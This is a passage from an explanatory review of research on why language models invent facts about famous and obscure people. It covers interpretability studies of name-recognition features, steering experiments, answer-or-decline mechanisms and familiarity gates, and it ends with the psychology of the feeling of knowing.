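| Unassociated errors missed | 45 | 125 |
| All errors missed | 101 | 129 |

Among popular people, associated errors are a minority of all errors but a majority of those the detectors miss. Questions about obscure people still produce more missed errors on average. But if users ask more than about 1.3 questions about popular people for each one about obscure people, most missed errors will be about popular people. The estimate assumes a separate detector for each kind of error and the same catch rate for popular and obscure people. It also overstates how useful the detectors are, because the one for associated errors wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

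Cheang and colleagues argue that associated errors pose the greater risk to users' trust, because they cluster on the subjects that people probably ask about most. They did not measure trust or harm, and they tested only two small models on four kinds of fact. They consider how many readers an error reaches, but not how much damage each error does.

Naming the wrong spouse in a celebrity's biography will mislead many people slightly, and the celebrity can correct the error publicly. An entirely made-up account of a private person may reach a single reader, such as an employer or a landlord, who has no other information about that person, and the person may never learn of it. Chat models reduce this risk by declining more often to answer questions about little-known people, but the tests with invented and obscure names show that they do so unevenly.

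## Inside the model: how recognising a name stops it declining

Chat models decline to answer questions about well-known subjects less often than questions about obscure ones, so something inside them must respond to how familiar a name is. Researchers have found such signals in several models. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they also traced how the signal for a familiar name can stop the model from declining. Experiments on other models support parts of that account and conflict with other parts.

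### Features and steering

For every token it processes, a language model builds up a long list of numbers, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. One number seldom stands for one concept, because the model represents far more concepts than it has numbers. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

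list ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a pattern across all 2,304 numbers, and each a is the strength of that pattern at the token. The b term is the same for every token. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so a small share of the patterns describes each token. The patterns are called features, and researchers label a feature by reading the passages where its strength is highest. If a feature is strong on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men" but zero on invented names, "known name" is a reasonable label.

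To test a label, researchers can steer the model by adding more of the pattern while the model runs:

new list = old list + α × d

Here α (alpha) sets the size of the change. The later layers work from the altered list, and the researchers compare the resulting output with the model's ordinary output. If adding an "unknown name" pattern makes the model start declining, that pattern can affect declining. This doesn't show that the model relies on the pattern in ordinary use, since a large change may produce a list of numbers that no real prompt would.

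### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

To find the first such features for names, in Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues recorded which features were active on the last token of each player, film, city or song. They then gave every feature a score:

known-name score = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active on 80% of known films and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.70 for films. The unknown-name score is the same subtraction in reverse. The researchers wanted features that work for all four types of name, so they took each feature's lowest score across the types and picked the feature for which this lowest score was highest. These made-up scores show how that differs from picking the best average:

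| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Feature B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Feature A has the better average but hardly separates known songs from unknown ones, so the method picks feature B. The researchers also dropped any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens, because it would respond to much more than names.

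The most general features were in the middle layers of the network. As a check, the researchers tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. They added the chosen pattern at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, at about twice the size of the model's internal activity there. When they added the unknown-name pattern, the model declined almost every time, whatever the type of name. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that no part of the network could write the unknown-name pattern, the model declined much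 less often.

Steering in the other direction, with the known-name feature, made the model decline only slightly less often, although in one example it made up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The model may not have been declining often enough for the rate to fall much. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) found that the same chat model, without steering, declined to answer 33% of 400 questions about unknown names. Still, if recognising a name were enough to suppress declining, steering this strong should have brought the rate close to zero.

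Google trained the feature dictionary on the base model, which has never learned to decline, yet the features changed how often the chat model declined. This suggests that pretraining built a signal for familiar names and that post-training linked declining to that signal.

The attention heads that copy a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature lowered their attention even for a known name, and adding the known-name feature raised it. Recognising a name may therefore contribute to invented details both by making the model less likely to decline and by supplying more material about the subject. For a celebrity such as Alan Turing, that material could include Cambridge, which Pythia ranked just behind Manchester.

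These experiments show that Gemma 2 distinguishes known names from unknown ones, but not how it handles a familiar name when it lacks the requested fact, which is the case that matters most for famous subjects. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name for which the model got exactly one attribute right, because they counted it as neither known nor unknown. The steering questions were about unknown names, apart from demonstrations such as the famous player.

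### Declining as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines one such case in a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It uses attribution graphs, which are built from a stand-in for the model. In the stand-in, a trained network with 30 million features replaces the model's multilayer perceptrons, the layers that process information within each token. The stand-in uses the original model's attention patterns for the prompt under study and adds a correction wherever its results differ from the original's.

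Because the stand-in consists of features, the researchers could calculate how much each feature raised or lowered every later feature and the next word of the reply. They removed the small contributions and grouped similar features by hand, which left a diagram of the main steps from prompt to reply. The diagram describes the stand-in, so they treated it as a hypothesis about the real model and tested it by raising or lowering groups of features there.

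Their first example was Michael Batkin, a name Haiku does not recognise. When they gave the model plain text to continue, as if it were a base model, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When they asked in chat which sport he plays and requested a one-word answer, it apologised and said it could not find a record of a sports figure by that name.

In the graph for the apology, the word "sport" activated features that raised the probability of naming a sport. Features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" raised the probability of an apology and had a stronger effect. These features are typically active in text where an AI assistant corrects a question or replies that it lacks the information.

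Two groups of features activated the "can't answer" features. The first responds to almost any chat prompt, which means that the "can't answer" features are on by default. The second consists of "unfamiliar name" features. The separate pieces of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activated these, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

Haiku answers many questions, so something must turn this default off. The researchers made a second graph for the same question about Michael Jordan, which the model answered with "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which lowered the "can't answer" features. Because those were weak or inactive, little stopped the model from naming the sport.

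### Four names and what happened when researchers intervened

Lindsey and colleagues repeated the comparison with two AI researchers, asking Haiku to name one paper by each. For Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, Haiku replied that he might be a researcher but that it had no reliable information about a specific paper. For Andrej Karpathy, who is much better known, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field, deep learning, that he did not write.

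| Name in the question | Ordinary reply | Change to the model | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin (sport) | Declines | Raise "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan (sport) | Basketball | Lower "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan (sport) | Basketball | Raise "unfamiliar name" features | Does not decline |
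| Josh Batson (paper) | Declines | Raise "known answer" features | An invented answer |
| Andrej Karpathy (paper) | A real paper by other people | Lower "known answer" features a lot | Declines in the end |

Batson and Karpathy are the best pair to compare because only the name in the question changes. For Batson, none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan graph were active. For Karpathy, several were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they made both the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features less active. As the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features, the other two groups became more active until Haiku declined to answer.

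A made-up calculation shows how weak recognition of a name can be enough to stop a model declining. Suppose the "can't answer" features start at 10 on any chat prompt, an unfamiliar name adds 4, and the "known answer" features subtract twice their activity. The total cannot fall below zero, and the model declines if the total is above 5.

| Name | "Known answer" activity | Calculation | Total | Result |
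|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 10 | 10 − 20 | 0 | Answers |
| Karpathy | 3 | 10 − 6 | 4 | Answers |
| Karpathy, after suppression | 2 | 10 − 4 | 6 | Declines |
| Batson | 0 | 10 + 4 | 14 | Declines |

Karpathy's name produces less than a third as much activity here as Jordan's, but that is enough to bring the total below the threshold for declining. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the model can name one of Karpathy's papers, so recognising his name is enough to cause a misfire. Once the model is going to answer, other features supply a title that fits his field, which makes the result a profile-consistent error.

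The "known answer" features were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan. This could be because he is less famous, or because the features respond partly to the question and this one was harder for the model. The graph does not show which. Haiku's wrong reply also does not prove that it had no Karpathy paper stored. Any paper he wrote would have been a correct answer, but Calderon and colleagues showed that large models often fail to recall facts they have encoded.

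### How far the Haiku evidence goes

Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. They call these examples "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operated in a specific case and may not operate in others. Even a successful graph covers a small fraction of what the model computed, and the simplified diagrams leave out still more.

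The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' ordinary activity, and some had unexpected results. For example, raising the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. The model may also link Jordan to his sport too strongly for any signal about his name to override.

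Each graph also describes a single prompt. In a joint post from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations compare an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program. Such a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. The Karpathy graph likewise shows what happened with one famous name, not how often famous names cause misfires.

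Several groups had by then rebuilt the method for small open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B and reproduced many of the original findings. The post's examples cover other abilities, including two-step reasoning, spelling and ambiguous sentences. Other experiments, using sparse autoencoders and simpler methods, have examined whether other models decline in the same way as Haiku.

### Finding the recognition signal in other models

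The signal is easy to find. Ferrando and colleagues saw similar features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though steering them had weaker effects than in Gemma 2 2B. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger reasoning model, where the best single feature separated known names from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.81. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle layers.

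Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested Gemma 2 2B with 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer on. The invented names were easy to detect because most sounded made up, but the signal varied among real subjects too, separating obscure ones from common ones.

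Despite this, the same model often made up answers about the names, including for roughly 70% of 100 invented subjects in one of the tests. A model can therefore have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer.

### Whether the signal controls declining

Steering experiments with these signals have given conflicting results. Galeone and colleagues found a feature that was active on 88% of the invented names and on none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not make the model decline more often, and the model answered two fewer questions about real subjects correctly. They also found that the average difference between the model's internal numbers for invented and real subjects separated the two groups perfectly, but adding this difference made the model decline less often.

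To explain this, Galeone and colleagues compared two directions in the model's list of numbers. The first best separates invented names from real ones, and the second raises the probability of words that begin a refusal, such as "No" or "cannot". They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and at most 0.20 in the other models. It was almost the same before and after post-training, so post-training had taught the model to decline without bringing the two directions closer together.

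The low cosine does not by itself explain the failure. Galeone and colleagues could easily steer output formatting, even though independently built directions for it had a similarly low cosine. Many different directions can detect the same thing, so the angle between one of them and the refusal direction is a poor guide to what steering will do.

Vicentino found that steering the single best feature in Qwen3.6-27B had no effect on how well the model's declining matched its knowledge. Switching off 200 features at once did have an effect, but it raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and cut correct answers from 8% to none. The model already answered few of these questions correctly, so the names are a poor stand-in for well-known subjects. The experiment still shows that a statistically strong effect on declining can come from damaging the model's recall.

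Che and Li tested whether Ferrando's features still affect declining when kept within the range they reach on real prompts. They first repeated the original steering on Gemma 2 2B, which raised the rate of declining about unknown names from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the unknown-name feature near the top of its natural range, and only at the name, the rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A value far beyond that range, still only at the name, raised it by 12 points. Much of the original effect therefore seems to depend on the strength of the steering and on applying it to the tokens after the name as well.

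They also tested the known-name feature on subjects with both a common name and a rare one, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher on questions that used the common name. When the researchers copied the model's whole list of numbers from the common name into the prompt with the rare name, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. When they copied only the strength of the known-name feature, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The common name evidently gives the model better access to its facts, but not through this feature.

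Their most direct test swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown names. In 148 pairs, Gemma declined on 41 more of the unknown names than of the known ones, a gap of 27.7 points. If a feature causes this gap, giving a known name the value from an unknown name should make the model decline more, and the reverse swap should make it decline less. The researchers also swapped a broader signal, the average difference between all the model's numbers for known and unknown names, and repeated this broader swap on 400 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B.

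| Signal swapped | Known name gets the unknown name's value: share of the gap reproduced | Unknown name gets the known name's value: share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-name feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-name feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, average difference | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average difference | 89% | 7% |

The right-hand column comes closest to measuring a misfire, because it shows whether a model stops declining when an unfamiliar name is made to look familiar inside it. In Gemma, the single features had small effects that could be chance, but the broader signal removed 61% of the gap. In Llama, the broader signal removed only 7%. Making a known name look unfamiliar had a large effect in Llama and a small one in Gemma.

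The test can detect real effects, since moving a separate signal for refusing instructions within its natural range raised refusals by 29 points. But the researchers changed the numbers at only one token, and later layers may have compensated for the change, so Llama's 7% could be too low. The results are still evidence against a single "known name" switch, at least in these two models. Recognition in Gemma seems to be spread over many features.

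An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests the same. Thousands of features were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin. Boosting these features to twice their strength made "basketball" the model's top prediction for Batkin, raising its probability from 3.4% to 12.5%. Boosting them to five times their strength made the model predict unrelated words. Switching off the Jordan features made "basketball" less likely for Jordan, but switching off the same number of random features lowered its probability about as much. The experiment used the base model, which doesn't tend to decline questions, so it tested which answer the model invents rather than whether it answers.

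The criticism of Ferrando's steering also applies to the Haiku study, whose interventions were far stronger than the features' ordinary activity. But the study's graphs calculate each feature's contribution at its actual strength on the prompt, and the interventions mostly matched the graphs' predictions. Nobody has yet run the swap test on Haiku's features, which would show how much of the model's declining depends on them.

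### Is declining really the default?

In Haiku, a chat prompt first activates the "can't answer" features, and a known name then weakens them. Smaller open models seem to work in a different order. Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores of the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of a refusal, such as "Unfortunately". The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline in 97.6% of cases.

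They then looked for the attention heads and perceptron layers that determine the difference between the two scores. In each of the ten models, a small share of these components was responsible, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers favoured answering, and their contributions added up. Components that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the total. When the researchers amplified the first group tenfold, the models almost never declined questions they could answer. Even when they amplified the second group a thousandfold, the models answered nearly as many unanswerable questions as before.

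None of these questions involved famous names. The models also had between 3 and 14 billion weights, so they are probably much smaller than Haiku. But the pattern suggests that these models tend to answer unless something makes them decline, whereas Haiku declines by default.

Kazei (2026) reached a similar view in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, using three even smaller models and 784 questions. One of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the 153 questions about obscure facts from before its training ended. It declined none of the 153. For instance, it confidently named the wrong actor as the winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The Oscars are a familiar subject, and the question contained no cue that the model lacked the answer. All 147 of the model's refusals were on questions about later events, and nearly all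 of those questions mentioned a year.

Kazei also found directions that made Qwen3-1.7B begin a refusal in place of a wrong answer. Only about a third of these replies ended in a refusal, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its internal numbers, worked equally well. Pushing the model in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers unchanged. In this model, the directions therefore control how a reply begins and have little to do with which facts the model holds. Kazei found no feature specific to invented answers, and concluded that when the model lacks a fact, it invents an answer by the same process that produces ordinary answers.

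Training probably explains some of these differences. Anthropic trained Haiku to avoid guessing when it answers as an assistant, and a default of declining is one way to do that. A small model with less of this training may learn only a few triggers for declining, such as a recent year or an odd name. Either kind of model may then fail to decline when a question contains a famous name, because the name turns off Haiku's default and doesn't activate the smaller model's triggers.

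The remedy would differ in each case. Galeone and colleagues partly repaired Gemma 2 2B by tilting the direction that detects invented names 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. When they added the tilted direction, the model declined 73% of a new set of questions with obviously invented names. On harder questions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", it declined 60%, compared with 13% without the repair. It wrongly declined 1.8% of questions about real subjects. But the method depends on the model detecting the name as invented. The model recognises Karpathy's name, so a repair for unfamiliar names would not correct its wrong answer about his papers.

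## Inside the model: can it tell that a fact is missing?

To prevent Haiku's wrong answer about Karpathy's papers, a developer would need a signal that depends on the requested fact as well as the name. Models may answer without the fact for one of two reasons. The recognition signal may be too coarse, so that it indicates that the model has information about Karpathy, but nothing inside the model indicates that a particular detail is missing. In that case, developers have to train the model to produce a better signal. Alternatively, the model may produce a signal that the detail is missing, but stronger signals in favour of answering outweigh it. Developers could then strengthen the missing-detail signal, or read it from the model's internal numbers and stop the reply.

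### Familiar names and invented championships

Models recognise many names without knowing the related facts, and this gap is wider for more famous subjects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that recognition of names rises in proportion to a subject's prominence, but the ability to give dates rises only weakly. Models gave wrong founding years in 37% to 47% of cases on the hardest questions, compared with under 1% for capital cities. Li and Shi asked open questions because a model may recognise someone through one fact but be unable to give another.

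Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested whether a signal for a familiar name also predicts a correct answer. He used four versions of Bielik, a Polish model family, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. For 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes, he asked who the person was and requested a one-sentence answer. At the last token of the question, before the reply began, he measured how concentrated the activity of a layer's neurons was:

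pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ (sum of all a²), concentration = sum of all pᵢ²

Here aᵢ is the activity of neuron i. The score is 1 if one neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons share it equally. He also used a related measure of spread, and trained a classifier on the model's internal numbers for comparison. The AUROC values below show how well these methods separated the groups.

| Bielik model | Famous or invented name? (concentration or spread) | Famous athletes described correctly | Right or wrong description? (concentration or spread) | Right or wrong description? (classifier) |
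|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.95 | 6 of 42 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 16 of 42 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 24 of 42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 33 of 42 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The smallest model separated famous from invented names almost as well as the largest, but described far fewer famous athletes correctly. A description counted as correct if a judge model accepted all five sampled replies. The method picks the best of dozens of layers, which can inflate the values in the last two columns. Even with shuffled labels, which contain no information, a classifier scored between 0.68 and 0.82. Only the largest model's 0.93 is well above that range, and it is based on nine wrongly described athletes, so Brzezinka treats it as suggestive.

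Many of the errors fit the subject's profile. For example, the models identified Robert Lewandowski as a footballer but could credit him with a world championship he never won. The familiarity signal doesn't catch this kind of error, because Lewandowski's name is familiar to the models.

The Bielik models declined only twice and hedged once in 2,520 replies, even though some of the questions were about people who do not exist. The request for one sentence may have discouraged declining, but it did not prevent it, since Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the same questions, declined in all five samples for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

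### Familiarity by degrees

Famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, so Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, also tested less famous names. He sorted 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians into ten equal groups by their views on Polish Wikipedia over a year, and added 240 invented ones. The twelve models came from four families: Bielik, PLLuM (which includes versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo with further training on Polish text), Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. He trained a classifier on each model's internal numbers to separate widely viewed subjects from invented ones, and used its output as a familiarity score.

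| Largest model in the family | Real or invented? (AUROC) | Correlation of familiarity with page views | Correct replies, most-viewed tenth | Replies that declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 68% | 0 of 1,600 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0.28 | 43% | 0 of 1,600 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 0.09 | 25% of those that did not decline | 779 of 1,600 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.11 | 16% | 0 of 1,600 |

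The score separated real from invented names in every family, but it rose clearly with popularity only in the Polish-adapted models. Model size does not explain the difference, since the correlation between score and popularity in Qwen3 was 0.08 at 1.7 billion weights and 0.11 at 14 billion. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 for Mistral NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 for Llama 3.1. A model probably needs a lot of training text about a group of subjects before the score reflects how well known each one is.

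But even a graded score applies to the subject as a whole. Every question in the experiment asked who or what something was, so the results don't show whether the score falls when a question asks for a detail the model lacks. If it doesn't fall, a question about Marie Curie's landlady would get the same high score as one about her birthplace.

### Familiarity and the policy of declining

Only Gemma-4-12B refused often enough for Brzezinka to test whether familiarity controls refusal. He took the model's average activations for famous athletes in a middle layer and subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones to get a "familiarity direction". He then added or subtracted this direction at every token while the model answered.

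Without steering, Gemma declined to describe 24% of the famous athletes and 73% of the obscure and invented ones. Steering the famous names towards "unfamiliar" raised the rate steadily to 100%. Steering the obscure and invented names towards "familiar" lowered it to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Steering along random directions of equal size never made it decline, and garbled the text at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect.

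These pushes were smaller than those in Ferrando's experiments on Gemma 2. By Brzezinka's formula, the push that stopped the model from ever declining to answer was about 13% of the overall size of the model's internal numbers at each token, and the push that made it decline for every famous athlete was about 39%. But he applied them at every token, tested only athletes, and built the direction from the same people he tested it on. The result shows that such a direction can control declining in Gemma-4-12B, but not that the model ordinarily uses it.

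A familiarity signal alone does not make a model decline to answer. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 had a usable familiarity signal but never declined in Brzezinka's larger test. Gemma declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their occupation, but only 3% of the time when asked about real cities, which suggests that training made it cautious about biographies. Brzezinka also found a separate direction for declining in a late layer. Pushing against this direction halved Gemma's refusals about obscure and invented athletes, while pushing towards it had no effect on refusals about famous ones.

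That policy also does not keep Gemma's remaining answers accurate. Of 149 real subjects that it did not decline to describe, it was right in most samples for only 13.

### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

A misfire, as defined earlier, requires that the model has not stored the requested fact. Calderon and colleagues, who tested encoding by supplying the original Wikipedia text up to just before the answer, make this condition hard to apply. They compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. For Gemini 3 Pro, their published rates work out as follows, assuming that thinking never loses a fact the model could already recall:

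| Per 1,000 facts | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled directly | 842 | 598 |
| Recalled only with thinking | 112 | 190 |
| Encoded but not recalled | 41 | 157 |
| Not encoded | 5 | 55 |

For the popular pages, the model failed to recall 158 facts directly, 153 of which it had encoded. A perfect internal signal of whether a fact was encoded would therefore let the model answer in 97% of these failures. To prevent errors, a signal would have to predict whether the model can recall the fact for the question at hand.

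Declining to answer would also be the wrong response to many of these failures, because thinking recovers 112 of the 158. A better system would distinguish facts it can recall at once from those that need more computation and those it should look up. Thinking rarely helps when a fact is not encoded. Across the models built for thinking, it recovered at most 20% of such facts, probably through inference or good guesses.

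The figures apply only to facts on Wikipedia. A detail from a single letter in an archive is much more likely to be missing from the model altogether. Some of the recall failures also concern reversed questions, where models could often recognise the right answer among four options even though they failed to produce it unaided.

An earlier study by Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, examined wrong answers to questions the model could also answer correctly. They asked Llama 2 7B for the same fact in several wordings and kept the cases with both right and wrong replies. When asked about the field of Isaac Barrow, Newton's teacher, the model answered mathematics for one wording but replied that the biographical information was unclear for another.

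Jiang and colleagues converted the model's internal numbers at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. At the layer where the correct answer did best, it ranked first in 78% of successful cases but only 31% of failed ones. In most failures, then, the model did not retrieve the answer, and in some, later layers suppressed an answer it had retrieved. A classifier based on how the chosen token's probability changed from layer to layer identified failures with 88% accuracy.

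This result may overstate how well the method detects fabricated facts, because nearly half of the failures in a hand-sorted sample were uncertain or irrelevant replies, not wrong names. Such replies are probably easier to detect than a plausible false detail. The test also used models from 2022 and 2023. In the hand-sorted sample, the type of failure had no significant link to the subject's popularity.

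### Early commitment, late correction

In most of these cases the model failed to retrieve a fact. Nguyen and colleagues studied whether a signal that a question has no available answer can fail to stop a reply. Their comparison of first-word scores, described earlier, gives what they call the commit-abstain margin:

margin = score of the likeliest token that begins an answer − score of the likeliest token that begins a refusal

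A margin of zero or more favours answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most likely refusing token (e³·²⁵ ≈ 26).

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. It separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.81 across ten models and three question sets, so the models' internal numbers contained information about whether a question was answerable. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

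To find out why, the researchers split the margin into contributions from each attention head and perceptron layer. They put an adjustable gate on each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they repeated the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. A component promoted answering if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and declining if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open.

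Because the components that promote answering mostly act first, the running total favoured answering more and more until about 80% of the way through the network, whether the model went on to answer an unanswerable question or decline it. The total then fell sharply in the cases that ended in a refusal. Suppose the early layers contribute +6 in total. If the late layers contribute −8, the margin is −2 and the model declines. If they contribute −4, the margin is +2 and the model answers. Removing the declining components switched 17% of decisions from declining to answering and 8% the other way.

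None of the three question sets tests missing details about famous subjects. One contains questions with no definite answer, such as questions about the future. Another pairs questions with passages that do not contain the answer, and a third leaves out a document needed for a chain of reasoning. The study also excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, so a question about Curie's landlady falls outside it. The wording of a question about the future often makes it clear that nobody can answer it, while the landlady question is worded much like one about Curie's birthplace.

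### Familiarity as a gate before answering

A gate is a check that decides whether a system should answer from memory, search the web or decline. Reading the familiarity score takes a single pass through the question, before the model produces any text. Brzezinka tested the score as a gate on 320 subjects per model that the classifier had not seen in training. He ranked the subjects by score, calculated the error rate for the top one, the top two and so on up to all of them, and averaged those rates to get the gate's result. He also tested semantic entropy, a method that samples five replies and measures how much their meanings differ.

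| Model | Errors with no gate | Familiarity gate | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 84% | 70% | 70% |
| PLLuM-12B | 92% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 92% | 94% |

The gate did as well on Bielik as a method that needs five complete replies, and slightly better than that method on Qwen3. All the error rates remain very high because the questions cover obscure Polish subjects. Gemma's results cannot be compared fairly because the judge often counted refusals as correct answers. Once Brzezinka removed the refusals, no gate helped much.

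He also reports that, for Bielik, the classifier beat a gate based only on page views. But lower scores are better, and the published scores of 0.662 and 0.606 would mean that page views did better if he lists them in the same order as the gates.

Applied to the earlier made-up example of 1,000 questions about famous people and 1,000 about obscure ones, a familiarity gate would leave most errors about famous people in place. Suppose it stops 2% of the questions about famous people and 95% of those about obscure ones:

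| | Famous people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without the gate | 70 | 240 |
| Wrong answers with the gate | 69 | 12 |
| Correct answers without the gate | 900 | 200 |
| Correct answers with the gate | 882 | 10 |

The gate cuts total errors from 310 to 81, but the share of errors about famous people rises from 23% to 85%. It also blocks 190 correct answers about obscure people, which a system would lose unless it sent those questions to a search engine. Brzezinka warns against presenting his gate as a hallucination detector for familiar subjects.

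Nguyen and colleagues built a gate that uses more than familiarity to decide whether the model should answer. They trained a small network on the individual contributions of the components they had found, instead of just the final margin. The network decided correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin, and wrongly declined 13% of answerable questions, down from 32%. It also did better than the margin on two question sets it had not been trained on. This is good evidence that a model's internal numbers can contain useful information missing from its reply, but it concerns the same kinds of unanswerable question.

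### Too coarse or overruled?

For well-known subjects, most of the direct evidence suggests that the model's internal signal is too coarse to detect a missing fact. Bielik's familiarity signal was nearly perfect for names but close to useless for telling correct descriptions of famous athletes from incorrect ones. Kazei similarly found that, for obscure facts, a classifier using Qwen3-1.7B's internal numbers predicted correct answers no better than one using only the text of the question. Cheang and colleagues' detectors also struggled with errors that draw on real information about the subject. All these tests used small models.

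The idea that other signals override a fact-level signal is best supported for questions with no available answer, where Nguyen and colleagues identified the components that outweighed the correction. Some of the failures in Jiang's study also fit this idea, because the right answer ranked first in a middle layer before later layers lowered its rank. Results from the classifier for the largest Bielik model hint that a fact-level signal may emerge as models grow.

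Kazei's results suggest that training matters more than size, at least among small models. He tested models on a sample of PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata, and measured how much better a classifier could predict correct answers from a model's internal numbers than from the question's text. The gain was 4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 6 for Qwen3-4B and 25 for Llama 3.2 3B. Some of Llama's gain may reflect how familiar the subject is, since models answer PopQA questions about popular subjects more accurately.

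When training the Llama 3 models, Meta generated refusals for questions the models had answered confidently but wrongly. Kazei found no similar step described in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. Such training targets missing facts rather than unfamiliar names, because it uses a model's own errors, including any about subjects it recognises. Kazei did not vary the training, so its effect on Llama's signal remains a plausible guess.

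## Human memory: familiar cues and the feeling of knowing

Psychologists studied a similar gap between recognition and knowledge in people long before language models existed. Someone who cannot recall an actor's name may still feel sure that it is somewhere in memory, a judgment psychologists call the feeling of knowing. This feeling might come from sensing the stored answer itself, or from cue familiarity, meaning how familiar the question seems. If it comes from cue familiarity, a well-known name could make people feel that they know a fact they never learned. The experiments on this question tested only people, so any comparison with language models is an inference across two separate literatures.

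### Recall, judgment, recognition

The standard method for studying the feeling of knowing comes from Hart's *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965), which reports two experiments with 22 and 16 participants. Participants tried to recall the answer to a question. If they failed, they judged whether they would recognise it and then took a multiple-choice test. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) give the example of a question about the planets with the options Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

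Hart found that these judgments predicted fairly well which answers people would recognise. Koriat (1995) notes that many later studies found the same link. Researchers often measure it with a statistic called gamma, which compares each question a person got right on the test with each one they got wrong:

gamma = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ (agreeing pairs + disagreeing pairs)

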